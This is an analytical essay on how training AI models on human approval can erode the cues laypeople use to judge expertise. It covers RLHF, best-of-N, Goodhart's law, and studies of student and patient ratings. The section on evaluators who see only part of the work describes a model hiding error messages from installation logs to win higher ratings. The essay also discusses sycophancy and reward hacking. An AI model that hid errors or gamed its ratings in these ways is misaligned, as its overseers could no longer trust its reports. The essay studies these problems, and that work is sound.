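# When experts are trained on the layperson's approval: what happens to the signs of credibility

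## How a layperson can choose between experts, and how AI models are trained on approval

The novice/expert problem is how someone who knows little about a field can reasonably decide which of its self-described experts to believe. It belongs to social epistemology, the branch of philosophy that studies how people gain knowledge from one another. Socrates raises a version of it in Plato's *Charmides*, where he wonders whether a man can tell a real doctor from someone who only pretends to be one. People face the problem every day, because nobody has time to master more than a few fields, and patients, jurors and voters have to act on what specialists tell them.

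People now ask AI language models, as well as human specialists, medical, legal and scientific questions whose answers they cannot check. Developers train these models partly on human approval. People rate answers, and the training makes highly rated kinds of answer more common. A model trained this way may be a very good adviser. But raters also like the outward signs by which a layperson recognises a good adviser, so training can produce those signs directly, with or without the knowledge that usually lies behind them. Philosophers described these signs with human experts in mind, mostly before the technology existed.

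### Goldman's two experts

Most later writers use the form Alvin Goldman gave the problem in *Experts* (2001), in which a novice must choose between two putative experts who contradict each other. The novice has no opinions about the field, or too little confidence in them to use them to judge the experts. A scientist assessing a colleague, by contrast, can compare the colleague's claims with her own views. Tyler Burge and Richard Foley both hold that a listener has some reason to believe what a speaker says before knowing anything about the speaker. Even if they are right, this doesn't help the novice choose, because it gives the novice a reason to believe each expert.

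Goldman looks for a solution by comparing the novice to a juror who hears two eyewitnesses. The juror did not see the crime, but can find out whether each witness was at the scene and how well each one sees. Goldman looks for something comparable for intellectual experts. By his definition, an expert has a substantial body of true beliefs about the field, more than the great majority of people have, and the skill to reach true answers to new questions. A "reputational" expert is someone widely believed to be an expert, rightly or wrongly. Novices cannot directly observe the first kind of expertise, so they need observable features that go along with it. A credibility cue, or cue, is a feature that a novice can observe and treats as evidence that an expert is right.

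Goldman lists five sources of evidence:

- the arguments the experts give for their own views and against each other's;
- agreement from other putative experts;
- appraisals by "meta-experts", which include degrees and other credentials;
- evidence of the experts' interests and biases;
- the experts' track records.

It is hard for a layperson to choose between experts by judging their arguments, because much of what an expert says in defence of a view is *esoteric*, meaning that the layperson cannot check it. They may not know the vocabulary, or they may understand the claim and still have no way to assess it. An *exoteric* claim is one the layperson can check. An esoteric claim can become exoteric, as the prediction of an eclipse does on the day the eclipse is due. When the premises of an argument are esoteric, the layperson can judge neither whether they are true nor how strongly they support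 the conclusion.

Goldman therefore separates two ways in which an argument might justify a belief. In direct argumentative justification, the hearer becomes justified in believing the conclusion by becoming justified in believing the premises and that they support it. Novices seldom achieve this. In indirect argumentative justification, the hearer watches how an expert performs, infers that she has the greater expertise because that would best explain the performance, and then infers that her conclusion is probably right. The hearer can do this without determining whether any of the esoteric premises are true.

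Goldman calls this kind of performance dialectical superiority and distinguishes it from mere debating skill. One expert shows it when she offers an apparent rebuttal to each piece of the other's evidence, while her own evidence goes unanswered. A novice cannot tell whether the rebuttals are any good or whether the unanswered evidence supports her view. Goldman suggests that the pattern is still a reasonable, though inconclusive, indicator that she knows more or has better methods for using what she knows. He puts much less weight on how quickly and smoothly she replies.

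The novice can use the remaining sources of evidence without assessing the experts' arguments, but these sources have limits. Agreement among experts counts only to the extent that they reached their views somewhat independently. Goldman thinks credentials are also a form of agreement, since examiners pass candidates who have mastered the methods and accept the same basic claims as the examiners. Experts' interests are easier for an outsider to discover. Goldman cites a 1999 study of published research on new cancer drugs, in which 38 per cent of the reports with non-profit sponsors reached unfavourable conclusions, against 5 per cent of those with drug-company sponsors. A bias shared by a whole field, such as a habit of overselling results to outsiders, is far harder to spot, and it also undermines the evidence from agreement.

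Goldman thinks track records may be a novice's best source of evidence, because a novice can sometimes check that an expert was right. An expert who has proved reliable in this way can then vouch for others. But these records can be hard to get. A juror, for example, has no opportunity to look up how often each expert witness has been right.

### What Goldman assumed

Indirect justification assumes that when an expert argues well, the most likely reason is that she knows a lot. She learned the field for reasons other than arguing well, and became able to answer objections as a by-product. Goldman does not state this assumption as a premise, but the inference from performance to expertise fails without it.

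Goldman acknowledges that polish can make skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses appear better informed than they are. In a footnote he cites a warning from Scott Brewer, who had written on scientific testimony in court, that demeanour is an especially untrustworthy guide where there is a lucrative "market" for demeanour itself. The sophists of ancient Greece supplied such a market, and adversarial legal systems still do. Goldman also notes that a witness regularly hired by defence lawyers has an economic reason to testify strongly, since her reputation as a witness depends on how she performs.

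Goldman's closest case to a language model is the hired witness, but the two still differ considerably. Lawyers may pick her for how she comes across, and she may play up to juries, but she presumably learned her field elsewhere, and jurors' verdicts did not form her beliefs about it. Coaching likewise changes how a person comes across, while her knowledge, if she has any, has another source. Goldman never considers an expert that was itself produced by novices' verdicts, one that began with many possible ways of answering and kept the ways that novices approved of. Whenever such an expert performs well, the explanation may be that it knows a lot, or that similar performances have won approval before.

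### Do the cues work even for human experts?

Neil Levy (2024), in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, thinks that Goldman's criteria fail novices even when AI isn't involved. He agrees that they are the appropriate criteria and that people use them, but objects that using them well takes the expertise novices lack.

Agreement among experts is a sign of credibility when they are suitably independent, but scientists depend on each other constantly and for good reason. A biologist, for example, accepts evolutionary theory partly on trust. The right amount of deference probably differs between glaciology and computational linguistics, and only someone who knows the field can tell when deference has become groupthink. Track records are also hard for a layperson to judge. If new brake pads work, that shows the mechanic can fit brake pads, but not that the car needed them. In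 public controversies, the two sides dispute the record itself, as economists and epidemiologists did over what pandemic lockdowns achieved. Levy expects that if laypeople judge by arguments, well-prepared debaters will outshine genuine experts every time, unless the experts are also skilled debaters.

Levy compares the novice to an "epistemic trespasser", an expert in one field who passes judgement in another. Philosophers who write about trespassing regard such judgements as unreliable, and a novice is even worse placed than a trespasser to judge whether a funding source is corrupting or a consensus is independent. On this view, the criteria can only extend trust that people already have. Someone who trusts a university will trust the people who hold its degrees, while someone who trusts a rival institution will reason in the same way, and just as conscientiously, about the people it honours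 and end up believing the opposite.

In his handbook chapter *Experts*, Thomas Grundmann describes a dilemma for novices who judge experts by their arguments. If they simply count objections and replies, a quack may score as well as a real expert, but they would need to be experts themselves to count only the good replies. Grundmann is more hopeful than Levy about relying on agreement among experts, provided that novices first have some other way of knowing who the relevant experts are. He proposes membership of the scientific community as a minimal mark of expertise, as long as science keeps to its own standards of selection. This helps novices find out what virologists think, but it helps less with judging a single answer from a source that no scientific community has admitted.

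Levy's case seems strongest for lasting disputes. As he points out, when a track record is public and easy to read, people have usually already used it to settle the dispute. So he examines controversies in which the cues have already failed. The cues still work tolerably well in much of ordinary life, such as when choosing between two mechanics, one of whom has a better record of repairs. For AI, his remark about debaters may matter more than his general pessimism. He worries about particular people who prepare themselves to look like experts, and training on approval could make every answer a model gives look like an expert's.

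### Applying the criteria to language models

Philosophers have begun to extend the problem of choosing between experts to AI. Ian Bell (2026), in *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays*, reports that Rico Hauswald calls the layperson's choice between competing AI systems the "subject/2-AI" problem. The most direct attempt to apply Goldman's criteria to AI systems is Parker DuVall's master's thesis, *The Epistemic Limits of Language Models* (2026), which assesses language models against criteria from Goldman, Grundmann and Carlo Martini. DuVall counts an expert as minimally credible if it satisfies even one criterion.

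DuVall concludes that dialectical competence is no longer a reliable way to pick out expertise when the supposed expert is a language model, though the model does not exactly fail the criterion. A human expert who cannot find a reply she would stand behind will probably offer none, so a quick and effective reply is some evidence of expertise. A language model can reply to practically any objection, right or wrong, so it need never be the silent party in Goldman's example. Agreement does better in the thesis, because a model with vast training data will nearly always give the consensus view. Human experts can also check the outputs and approve them, but DuVall considers this approval too easy to get. Someone who took all their opinions on microbiology from a magic 8-ball could earn it if the ball happened to be right.

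P.D. Magnus reaches a similar conclusion about style in *On trusting chatbots*. People who learn to write like a physicist usually pick up some physics, so a convincing style is a modest sign of knowledge. A language model can learn the style without the physics. Magnus's examples of bad answers come from ChatGPT 3.5, and newer models are right much more often. But the point about style does not depend on the error rate, because a model that is usually right can still write fluently when it is wrong, which is when the novice needs a warning.

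Both DuVall and Magnus trace the problem to the amount of text a model has absorbed and its skill at imitation. Magnus mentions human feedback only as a nudge to the quality and tone of the output, which seems to leave out much of the explanation. Imitation alone would give a model the manner of experts, cranks and everyone in between, but a later stage of training, which uses human feedback, favours the manner that people like.

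### How training on approval works

In that stage, called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers train a model to produce answers that people, or another model imitating them, rate highly. They start with a model that can already predict text and has usually been trained on some example answers. The standard procedure then has four steps.

1. The developers collect prompts, such as users' questions, and have the model generate two or more answers to each.
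2. People compare the answers and mark which they think is better. Their guidelines may well tell them to reward accuracy, but they have limited time and may know little about the subject.
3. The developers use these choices to train a second network, the reward model, which takes in a prompt and an answer and returns a single number as a score.
4. The original model generates new answers, the reward model scores them, and a learning algorithm adjusts the original model to make high-scoring answers more probable. This cycle repeats many times, and no person needs to look at most of the answers.

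The third step has a simple mathematical core. If two answers *A* and *B* to the same prompt receive the scores *r(A)* and *r(B)*, the usual reward model gives the probability that a person prefers *A* as

P(*A* preferred to *B*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(*r(A)* − *r(B)*))).

Two answers with equal scores are equally likely to be chosen, and an answer that leads by two points has about an 88 per cent chance of being chosen. Training adjusts the scores to make the choices that people actually made as probable as possible. The calculation has no term for truth, so the scores will favour whatever raters prefer, whether that is true answers or answers with a confident opening paragraph.

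In the fourth step, developers commonly maximise the average score minus a penalty that grows as the model's answers drift from those it gave at the start. The penalty is needed because the reward model was trained only on the kinds of answer that people rated. Its scores for very different answers can be badly wrong, and optimising without a penalty tends to produce answers that it scores too highly. In a simpler method, best-of-N, developers leave the original model unchanged, draw N answers to a prompt and keep the one with the highest score. Raising N selects more strongly for whatever the reward model scores highly.

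Not all training signals depend on approval in this way. For much of mathematics and programming, developers can reward an answer for passing an automatic check. Where no such check exists, they can give a judge model a rubric, a list of criteria for a good answer, and use its verdicts as the reward. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (Marchal, Chan and colleagues, 2026) describes this development. A rubric can bring the reward closer to the truth if the judge can identify which answers meet it. The criterion "cites the correct dosage", for example, is hard to apply if the judge lacks that information.

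### Correctness, approval and predicted approval

Correctness, approval and predicted approval are easy to confuse. Suppose someone asks whether two medicines are safe to take together, and a model wrongly answers that they are, with a clear account of how each drug works. The answer's *correctness* depends on the drugs. *Approval* is an evaluator's verdict that the answer is good or correct, and a rater without medical training might well give it. *Predicted approval* is the reward model's score, which can differ from both. If raters have tended to prefer long, well-organised answers, the reward model may give a high score to one that an actual rater would reject as padded.

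The gap between predicted and actual approval is a statistical prediction error. More ratings will usually narrow it, particularly ratings of the answers the model now gives. The gap between approval and correctness arises from what the evaluators don't know. A rater who faces an esoteric answer is in the position of Goldman's novice, with only cues to go on. More ratings from people who cannot check a claim would only help developers predict more exactly what such people approve of. To narrow this second gap, evaluators need more knowledge, more time or better tools, or they need to judge only claims they can check.

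Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is the principle that a measure tends to become less reliable once people make it a target. This can happen in two places in RLHF, because the reward score is used to measure approval and approval is used to measure correctness. If the score stops tracking approval, developers can find out by showing high-scoring answers to new raters, who will dislike them. The same test won't reveal that approval has stopped tracking correctness, because the raters will still like the answers.

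## Why a sign of expertise loses value when experts are selected for showing it

A cue helps a novice only if it appears more often with right answers than with wrong ones. Its *likelihood ratio* is the chance that a right answer shows the cue, divided by the chance that a wrong answer shows it. A cue with a ratio of 1 carries no information. To use a cue, a novice multiplies the prior odds that the answer is right by the ratio. Goldman uses the same arithmetic to work out how much a second expert's agreement should add to the first expert's opinion.

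Suppose a model answers 60 per cent of questions correctly, so the odds that an answer is right are 1.5 to 1. Suppose also that a cue, such as a reply to the most obvious objection, appears in 80 per cent of its right answers and 30 per cent of its wrong ones, a ratio of about 2.67. Multiplying 1.5 by 2.67 gives odds of 4 to 1, so an answer with the cue has an 80 per cent chance of being right, compared with 30 per cent for an answer without it.

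### Selecting for the cue

Now suppose the developers select for the cue. On each question they draw N answers and keep one that shows the cue, if there is one. The model's conclusion on any given question is fixed, so the tries differ only in presentation, and each try is independent of the others. When the conclusion is wrong, one try lacks the cue with probability 0.7, and all N tries lack it with probability 0.7^N. When the conclusion is right, the corresponding probability is 0.2^N. After selection, the likelihood ratio is therefore

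(1 − 0.2^N) / (1 − 0.7^N).

| Tries (N) | Right answers with the cue | Wrong answers with the cue | Likelihood ratio | Chance that an answer with the cue is right, for a 60% model | The same, for an 85% model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 30% | 2.67 | 80% | 94% |
| 4 | 99.8% | 76% | 1.31 | 66% | 88% |
| 16 | nearly 100% | 99.7% | 1.00 | 60% | 85% |

This fall towards 1 is called *cue collapse*. Most right answers already had the cue, so selection raised the cue's frequency more among wrong answers. At N = 16, a novice who sees the cue can judge whether the answer is right no better than someone who hasn't read it. An answer without the cue would almost certainly be wrong, but the novice would see one only about once in 750 questions.

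The last column shows a model that training has made right 85 per cent of the time, with the same cue rates before selection. The cue is again worthless at N = 16, but a novice who always believes this model will be right 85 per cent of the time. That is better than the 80 per cent a novice could reach with the weaker model when its cue still worked.

Accuracy and the evaluators' *false positive rate*, the share of wrong answers that they accept as right, therefore need to be measured separately. If evaluators accept every answer that shows the cue, their false positive rate rises from 30 per cent with no selection (N = 1) to 99.7 per cent at N = 16, whichever model they are judging. They accept a wrong answer on 12 per cent of all questions with the weaker model and no selection, and on 15 per cent with the better model at N = 16. The better model gives fewer wrong answers, but evaluators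 accept more of them in total, and neither measure alone would show both changes.

### When selection improves the answers

The example assumes that the model reaches the same conclusion on every try. Suppose instead that each try reaches a conclusion independently and is right 60 per cent of the time. Selecting for the cue then favours right answers, because they show it more often. As N grows, nearly every answer that the developers keep has the cue, and 80 per cent of those answers are right. The cue no longer helps the novice, because the developers have already used it to choose better answers. Real models probably do some of each, so selection can improve accuracy on questions where a model's conclusions vary, but improves only the presentation where the model is consistently wrong.

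*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) uses the formula M = G + ξ, where M is the measure that people optimise, G is their real goal and ξ is the discrepancy. For a model trained on approval, M could be the approval, G the quality of the answer and ξ whatever pleases raters for other reasons. If G and ξ both follow bell curves and G varies more, then raising the threshold on M keeps raising the average quality of the answers that pass it. Majka and El-Mhamdi call this outcome "benign". Among the answers that pass, however, the correlation between M and G shrinks towards zero as the threshold rises.

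The result depends heavily on how the discrepancy ξ is distributed. Majka and El-Mhamdi also construct a case where ξ has a heavy tail (extreme values are far more common than under a bell curve) and large discrepancies tend to go with low quality. The highest scores then come from ξ, and average quality falls towards its minimum as selection gets stricter. They call this the "strong" form of Goodhart's law.

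Selection can also help at first and do harm later. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) defines reward hacking in best-of-N and similar methods as the point past which true quality falls while the score keeps rising. One remedy is to choose among high-scoring candidates at random, with better odds for better scores, instead of always taking the top one. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports a test of this remedy on models that control robots, with 75 candidates for each choice. The remedy helped modestly, but making the choice very random lost most of the gain from using scores.

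### How much training raises any feature

Best-of-N is easy to analyse, but developers usually change the model itself. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, prove a formula that covers this case. They wanted to explain sycophancy, a model's tendency to endorse what the user believes even when it is false, but the formula holds for any feature of an answer:

average of *g* after training − average of *g* before = Cov(*g*, e^(β*r*)) / Z.

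- *g* is the feature, for example 1 if an answer has the cue and 0 if it doesn't.
- *r* is the score that the reward model gives the answer.
- β is the strength of optimisation. Training multiplies the penalty for drift by 1/β, so a larger β means a weaker penalty.
- e^(β*r*) is the weight that training gives the answer, which grows exponentially with its score.
- Cov is the covariance among the original model's answers to the same prompt. It is positive if answers with the feature tend to have the larger weights.
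- Z is the average weight of those answers.

The proof starts from the model with the highest average score after the penalty, which gives each answer its old probability times e^(β*r*), divided by Z so that the probabilities add up to 1. The new average of *g* is the old average of *g* × e^(β*r*), divided by Z. Subtracting the old average of *g* leaves the covariance divided by Z. Real training only approximates this ideal model, because developers have limited data and computing power.

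The worked example fits the formula if the score depends only on the cue. Suppose β is large enough that an answer with the cue gets ten times the weight of one without it. On questions the model gets wrong, the covariance is 0.3 × 0.7 × 9 = 1.89 and Z is 3.7, so the cue becomes 51 percentage points more common and reaches 81 per cent. On questions it gets right, the covariance is 1.44 and Z is 8.2, so the cue gains 18 points and reaches 98 per cent. The likelihood ratio drops from 2.67 to 1.2, although the training treated right and wrong answers the same way.

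For best-of-N, Shapira and colleagues show that the change in the average of *g* equals

N × Cov(*g*, U^(N−1)),

where U is the share of the original model's answers that score no higher than the answer in question. An answer in the middle of the range has U = 0.5, and at N = 16 its U^(N−1) is about 0.00003. Almost all the weight is on the few answers at the top.

In both versions, the top of the range can matter more than the average. Under weak optimisation, a feature becomes more common if answers that have it score higher on average, but under strong optimisation a few answers with extremely high scores can dominate the covariance and even reverse its sign. Raters could therefore dislike a mannerism in general and still get more of it, if it occurs in the answers that the reward model scores highest.

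The penalty for drift offers less protection than one might hope. Developers usually quantify drift with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) cites a result of Beirami and colleagues that best-of-N moves a model by at most ln N − (N − 1)/N, which is about 1.8 for N = 16. In the worked example, giving every wrong answer the cue takes a divergence of only ln(1/0.3), about 1.2, because the model could already write that way. The size of the penalty also doesn't depend on whether the model has moved towards truth or polish.

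### When a cue keeps its value

If the reward depends only on whether an answer is correct, the cue keeps its value. Training then gives all right answers one weight and all wrong answers another, so 80 per cent of right answers and 30 per cent of wrong ones still show the cue. If this training raises the model's accuracy from 60 to 85 per cent, an answer with the cue has a 94 per cent chance of being right. The cue also becomes more common, rising from 60 to about 73 per cent of all answers, because more answers are right. So an increase in how often a cue appears after training does not show that it has lost its value.

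Developers come closest to this ideal where they can check answers automatically. Shapira and colleagues regard any bias in a reward based on such checks as a mistake in specifying the check. When the reward comes from people's preferences, they think a bias in it reflects a bias in those preferences.

A cue can also last if it is hard to produce for a false answer. Suppose only 1 per cent of the model's wrong answers show it, instead of 30. After 16 tries the ratio is still nearly 7, but after 100 it falls to 1.6. Best-of-N can only return answers that the original model might have given, so, as *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* notes, finding a rare exploit depends on how rare it is and how many tries the developers make. Difficulty therefore only delays collapse, unless a false answer can never show the cue, as with a proof that passes a sound automatic checker. Having a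 second model attack false claims in a debate is one attempt to make them harder to defend.

Economists have studied something similar in people. In Michael Spence's theory of signalling, an action reveals ability if it is easier for able people than for others. In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) studied Freelancer.com, where workers bid for coding jobs with a short written proposal. Before language models were widely used, employers valued a proposal that was one standard deviation better tailored to the job as much as a $26 cut in the price. Bids in the sample ran from $30 to $250. Employers had reason to value tailoring because it took effort, and effort predicted whether the worker would complete the job. After language models spread, tailoring no longer predicted completion among hired workers.

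Cui, Dias and Ye (*Signaling in the Age of AI*, 2025) studied a tool for writing these proposals that the same site launched in April 2023. Workers whose earlier proposals were least tailored gained the most from it, much as wrong answers do in the worked example. Employers couldn't see who had used the tool. The correlation between tailoring and being contacted by an employer fell by 52 per cent, and it fell even for proposals that workers wrote without the tool. Employers gave more weight to workers' reputation scores instead. That may not help them much, because Galdin and Silbert estimate that reputation and other visible characteristics account for only about 3 per cent of the variation in workers' ability.

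On Freelancer.com, the cue became easy for everyone to produce, and nobody was selecting workers' proposals over many rounds of training. But the studies do show that real people lost a useful cue, and that the loss also affected those who never faked it. They don't settle how much harm followed. Galdin and Silbert simulated a market with no written signals and found that employers hired the most able fifth of workers 19 per cent less often. Cui and colleagues, however, found no change in overall hiring, wages or job completion in the months after the launch.

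Selection also has little effect when the model's behaviour hardly varies. For a feature that an answer either has or lacks, Shapira and colleagues show that the change is proportional to *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the share of the original model's answers that have the feature. This product is largest when *p* is one half and close to zero when *p* is near 0 or 1. If a model knows an answer well enough to give it regardless of what the user believes, it produces almost no agreeable falsehoods for training to amplify. An extreme reward can still offset a small product, so steady behaviour protects best when the reward isn't badly wrong.

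### Evaluators who see only part of the work

In the cases so far, evaluators saw the whole answer, even if they couldn't judge it. When a model runs commands or searches the web, they may see only a fraction of what it did. In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) prove what RLHF leads to in that situation.

Their evaluator is competent and has consistent preferences, but sees only some of the events. From these she forms beliefs about what happened, and she rates the model by how good she expects the outcome to be. Training then maximises *apparent* performance, the average quality that she infers, when it should maximise *true* performance. Sometimes she will overestimate the model and sometimes underestimate it. On average,

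apparent performance − true performance = overestimation − underestimation.

If the model that looks best to her truly performs worse than the best model, its apparent performance is still at least as high, so the gap on the left must be larger for it. She must therefore overestimate it more, underestimate it less, or both. Lang and colleagues call the greater overestimation *deceptive inflation*, but they do not mean that the model intends to deceive. They call it *overjustification* when the model reduces underestimation at the expense of doing the job well. The theorem assumes that what happened fully determines what the evaluator sees.

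In their example of deceptive inflation, an assistant has to install two pieces of software, and the evaluator reads only the log. The assistant can add a few characters to a command to discard any error messages. If the log doesn't mention the second program, either the assistant never tried to install it or the installation failed and the assistant hid the error. An evaluator who thinks hiding is unlikely will rate a log that omits the second program above one that shows an error, so training will favour hiding errors. In simulations, the assistant switched to honest logging at exactly the level of evaluator suspicion that the theory predicted. In the example of overjustification, the evaluator dislikes long logs but suspects that the assistant skipped any installation the log doesn't mention, so the assistant learns to produce long logs.

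A novice can see every word of an esoteric answer, so the theorem doesn't strictly apply. But the case is similar, because a novice can get the same impression from a sound argument and an unsound one, just as two different events can produce the same log.

A result in the appendix matters more for novices. If the evaluator knows exactly how the model behaves and reasons perfectly from what she sees, the model's apparent and true performance are equal. Her errors cancel out on average, even if she sees nothing. Lang and colleagues call these assumptions unrealistic, but the worked example shows the effect they would have. At N = 16, an evaluator who still uses the old ratio of 2.67 gives every answer with the cue an 80 per cent chance of being right, and overestimates the model by 20 percentage points. One who knows about the selection correctly gives them 60 per cent, but still can't tell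 which answers are wrong.

### Is training history evidence of interest?

Knowing how a model was trained therefore changes what a novice should believe. Such knowledge fits on Goldman's list if it counts as evidence of an expert's interests and biases. Goldman is concerned that interests can make an expert's opinions less accurate, even when she is sincere and unaware of their influence. Training a model on approval can have the same effect, though it seems odd to say that the model has an interest in approval the way a witness has an interest in her fee.

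Holman and Bruner, in *Experimentation by industrial selection*, use the history of medicine and a formal model to argue that industry funding can bias a scientific community without corrupting any individual in it. This requires only that researchers use different methods and that the system rewards merit. A company can then support honest researchers whose methods happen to suit its products. Training on approval similarly selects among ways of answering, and it can produce a bias whether or not the model has anything like a motive.

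Unlike a paid expert's bias, a bias toward approval usually has no fixed direction. A reader who learns that a drug company paid for a study knows to be cautious about conclusions that favour the drug. Training on approval favours whichever answer looked good to raters, and on most questions the novice doesn't know which answer that was. The main exception is a question on which the user has already given an opinion, because the bias is then probably toward agreeing with it.

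In this respect, training history looks more like information about an instrument. Majszak and Sartori (2026), in *AI, Experts, and Epistemic Authority*, argue that an AI system can be both a "scientific instrument" and an "expert". If a manufacturer kept adjusting a bathroom scale until customers were happy with their readings, that history would be evidence of a commercial interest, and it would also affect how reliable a reading is. Training on approval can count as an interest in Goldman's sense, but knowing about it mainly helps a novice correct the likelihood ratios of the other cues.

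Selection for a cue moves its ratio towards 1, so the novice should go back to the model's general rate of being right, 60 or 85 per cent in the example. It would be a mistake to treat a polished answer as probably wrong, unless wrong answers show more polish than right ones. The novice needs to get the general rate from another source, such as a track record.

The history is also less helpful in choosing between two models. Under Goldman's rule, if a novice has strong evidence that one expert is biased, no such evidence about the other, and no other reason to prefer either, the novice may trust the other more. When both models learned from approval, the novice can't use this difference to choose between them. *Living with Ignorance*, a chapter about relying on experts who may have their own agendas, raises the same difficulty with human experts. All the available experts may be biased, or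 the novice may not know which ones are.

If one of the two models still argues more impressively, it could have been better trained to argue. Frankel and Kartik (2019), in *Muddled Information*, analyse people who differ both in how they would naturally act and in how easily they can game a signal. As incentives to send the signal grow, it reveals more about people's gaming ability and less about how they would naturally act. They also find that showing the signal to more observers can make it less informative for those already using it.

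Levy's objection that it takes expertise to use Goldman's criteria well applies here too. A novice who learns only that people rated the answers doesn't know which cues the raters liked or how strongly the developers selected for them. With the 60 per cent model, an answer that shows the cue has a 60 to 80 per cent chance of being right, depending on how strong the selection was. With the 85 per cent model the range is 85 to 94 per cent, so a novice loses much less by ignoring the cue.

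Features that raters never looked at may also be unreliable signs of expertise. The formula of Shapira and colleagues contains the reward, not the raters' intentions, so any feature that tends to go with high scores becomes more common, including one that nobody noticed. If raters like detailed answers, and detailed answers contain more citations, training can increase the number of citations even if no rater ever opened one.

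## Human precedents: teachers rated by students and doctors rated by patients

Universities and health systems were using ratings from students and patients to decide on promotion and pay well before anyone trained a model on approval. Students can't easily judge how well a professor covers a subject they don't yet know, and patients often can't tell whether a treatment was the right one. In both professions, though, researchers can compare the ratings with later outcomes. Most of the research is about whether the ratings measure the work well, but the worry about training on approval depends more on whether being rated changes the work.

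### Calculus at the US Air Force Academy

Students usually choose their professors, so differences in results may only reflect which students chose which professors. At the US Air Force Academy, an algorithm assigns students to sections of each core course at random, within groups such as women and recruited athletes. Every section follows the same syllabus and takes the same exam. Carrell and West (2010), in *Does Professor Quality Matter?*, used records of 10,534 students who attended between 2000 and 2007. They concentrated on introductory calculus because the professors divided the marking of that exam by question, with one marking question 1 for all students and another marking question 2, so a lenient marker couldn't raise only their own class's grades.

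Whatever their major, these students then had to take courses that build on calculus, including Calculus II, physics and aeronautics. Carrell and West could therefore score each calculus professor separately on how well their students did in calculus and how well the same students did in the later courses, adjusting both scores for the students' earlier abilities.

Professors who ranked high on their students' calculus results tended to rank low on results in the follow-on courses. The correlation between the two rankings was −0.68, although a direct estimate of the relationship was too imprecise to rule out zero. Students' ratings of how effectively the professor had helped them learn had a rank correlation of 0.36 with calculus results and −0.31 with follow-on results. The professor who came last on follow-on results had the sixth-best ratings. Higher ratings went with worse follow-on results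 on all six rating questions that Carrell and West report, though three of these results were significant only at the 10 per cent level.

On one question, students rated the instructor's knowledge of the material, which is as close as they come to rating expertise directly. This was among the three weaker results, but here too higher ratings went with worse performance in later courses. Experience was a better guide. Students whose professors had taught for more than three years did worse in calculus but better afterwards. If the pattern in the ratings is real, the likelihood ratio of a good rating is below 1, and a student who cares only about later courses should lean towards the professor with worse ratings. The gain would be small, because a professor one standard deviation better on follow-on results raised students' later scores by only 5 per cent of a standard deviation.

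Carrell and West can only speculate about the cause. All the professors saw the exam in advance, so the less experienced ones may have taught to it while the others covered more material. Students who had an easy time in calculus may have learned poor study habits. Or students with a disappointing calculus grade may have worked harder in the next course. In that case the follow-on score reflects the students' own extra effort as well as the professor's teaching, and the ratings were less mistaken than they look.

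### Bocconi, and studies that find no relationship

Braga, Paccagnella and Pellizzari (2011), in *Evaluating students' evaluations of professors*, found much the same at a civilian university, Bocconi in Milan. They studied students who entered in 1998, whom the university had randomly assigned to classes for each compulsory course. Students of the most effective teacher later scored 23 per cent of a standard deviation higher than students of the least effective, a difference worth about 14 euros a month in starting pay. Teachers whose students went on to do better received lower ratings, while teachers whose students got high grades in the current course received higher ones. Bocconi's teachers marked their own classes, so generous marking may partly explain the link between high grades and high ratings.

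Braga and colleagues suggest that students rate their own experience of a course, counting both what they got out of it and the effort it took. A good teacher demands effort, which weaker students find hardest. Two further findings fit this account. Ratings agreed better with teachers' measured effectiveness in classes with more students who had done well on the admission test, and students gave lower ratings on cold and rainy days.

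Other researchers dispute whether ratings and learning are related at all. Older meta-analyses found that students learned more from highly rated teachers, and Cohen's (1981) put the correlation at about 0.43. Uttl, White and Gonzalez (2017), in *Meta-analysis of faculty's teaching effectiveness*, concluded that there is no relationship. They looked only at learning within a single course, where Carrell and West had found a modest positive link, and not at later courses. The evidence that students learn less from highly rated teachers comes from calculus at one institution and a single year's intake at another. It seems safer to conclude that ratings are a poor measure of learning than that students should favor poorly rated teachers.

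### Do satisfied patients die sooner?

In *The Cost of Satisfaction*, Fenton, Jerant and colleagues (2012) followed 51,946 adults from a national US survey. Participants rated their care from 0 to 10 and reported how often their doctors listened carefully, explained things clearly, showed respect and spent enough time with them. The researchers compared the most satisfied quarter with the least satisfied, adjusting for income, insurance, health and previous use of care.

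In the following year, the most satisfied patients had 12 per cent higher odds of a hospital admission. They cost 8.8 per cent more to treat, and spending on their prescription drugs was 9.1 per cent higher. Their odds of an emergency department visit were 8 per cent lower, a difference of borderline statistical significance. The researchers could also trace deaths among 36,428 of the patients, over an average of 3.9 years. The most satisfied had a 26 per cent higher risk of dying (confidence interval 5 to 53 per cent). Excluding patients who had both poor self-rated health and at least three chronic diseases raised the figure to 44 per cent.

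Fenton and colleagues suggest that doctors may please patients by agreeing to tests and drugs that do little good and sometimes do harm. Ron Hays, a specialist in patient surveys, disputed this explanation in a talk, *Can patients be satisfied to death?* (2015). He argued that sicker patients, who are more likely to die, may also be more satisfied because they get more of their doctors' time. He also found the link between satisfaction and death implausibly strong, since it made a good experience look more dangerous than a major chronic disease.

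Hays had helped to reanalyse the same data. Xu, Buta and colleagues (2015), in *Methodological Considerations When Studying the Association between Patient-Reported Care Experiences and Mortality*, separated deaths that medical care can prevent from deaths that it can't. The link with satisfaction was statistically significant only for the deaths that care can't prevent. But the increases in risk that Hays gives are nearly equal, at 26 per cent for those deaths and 23 per cent for the preventable ones. Only 21 per cent of the deaths were preventable, so the estimate for them is much less certain.

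The link was no weaker for deaths that good care could not have prevented, which counts against Fenton's explanation. But the test is imperfect, because a death caused by needless treatment may not count as one that good care could have prevented. Satisfaction was also unstable, and more than half of the patients were in a different quarter of the satisfaction ranking a year later. Those who stayed in the most satisfied quarter had a risk of death only 9 per cent higher than those who stayed in the least satisfied, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

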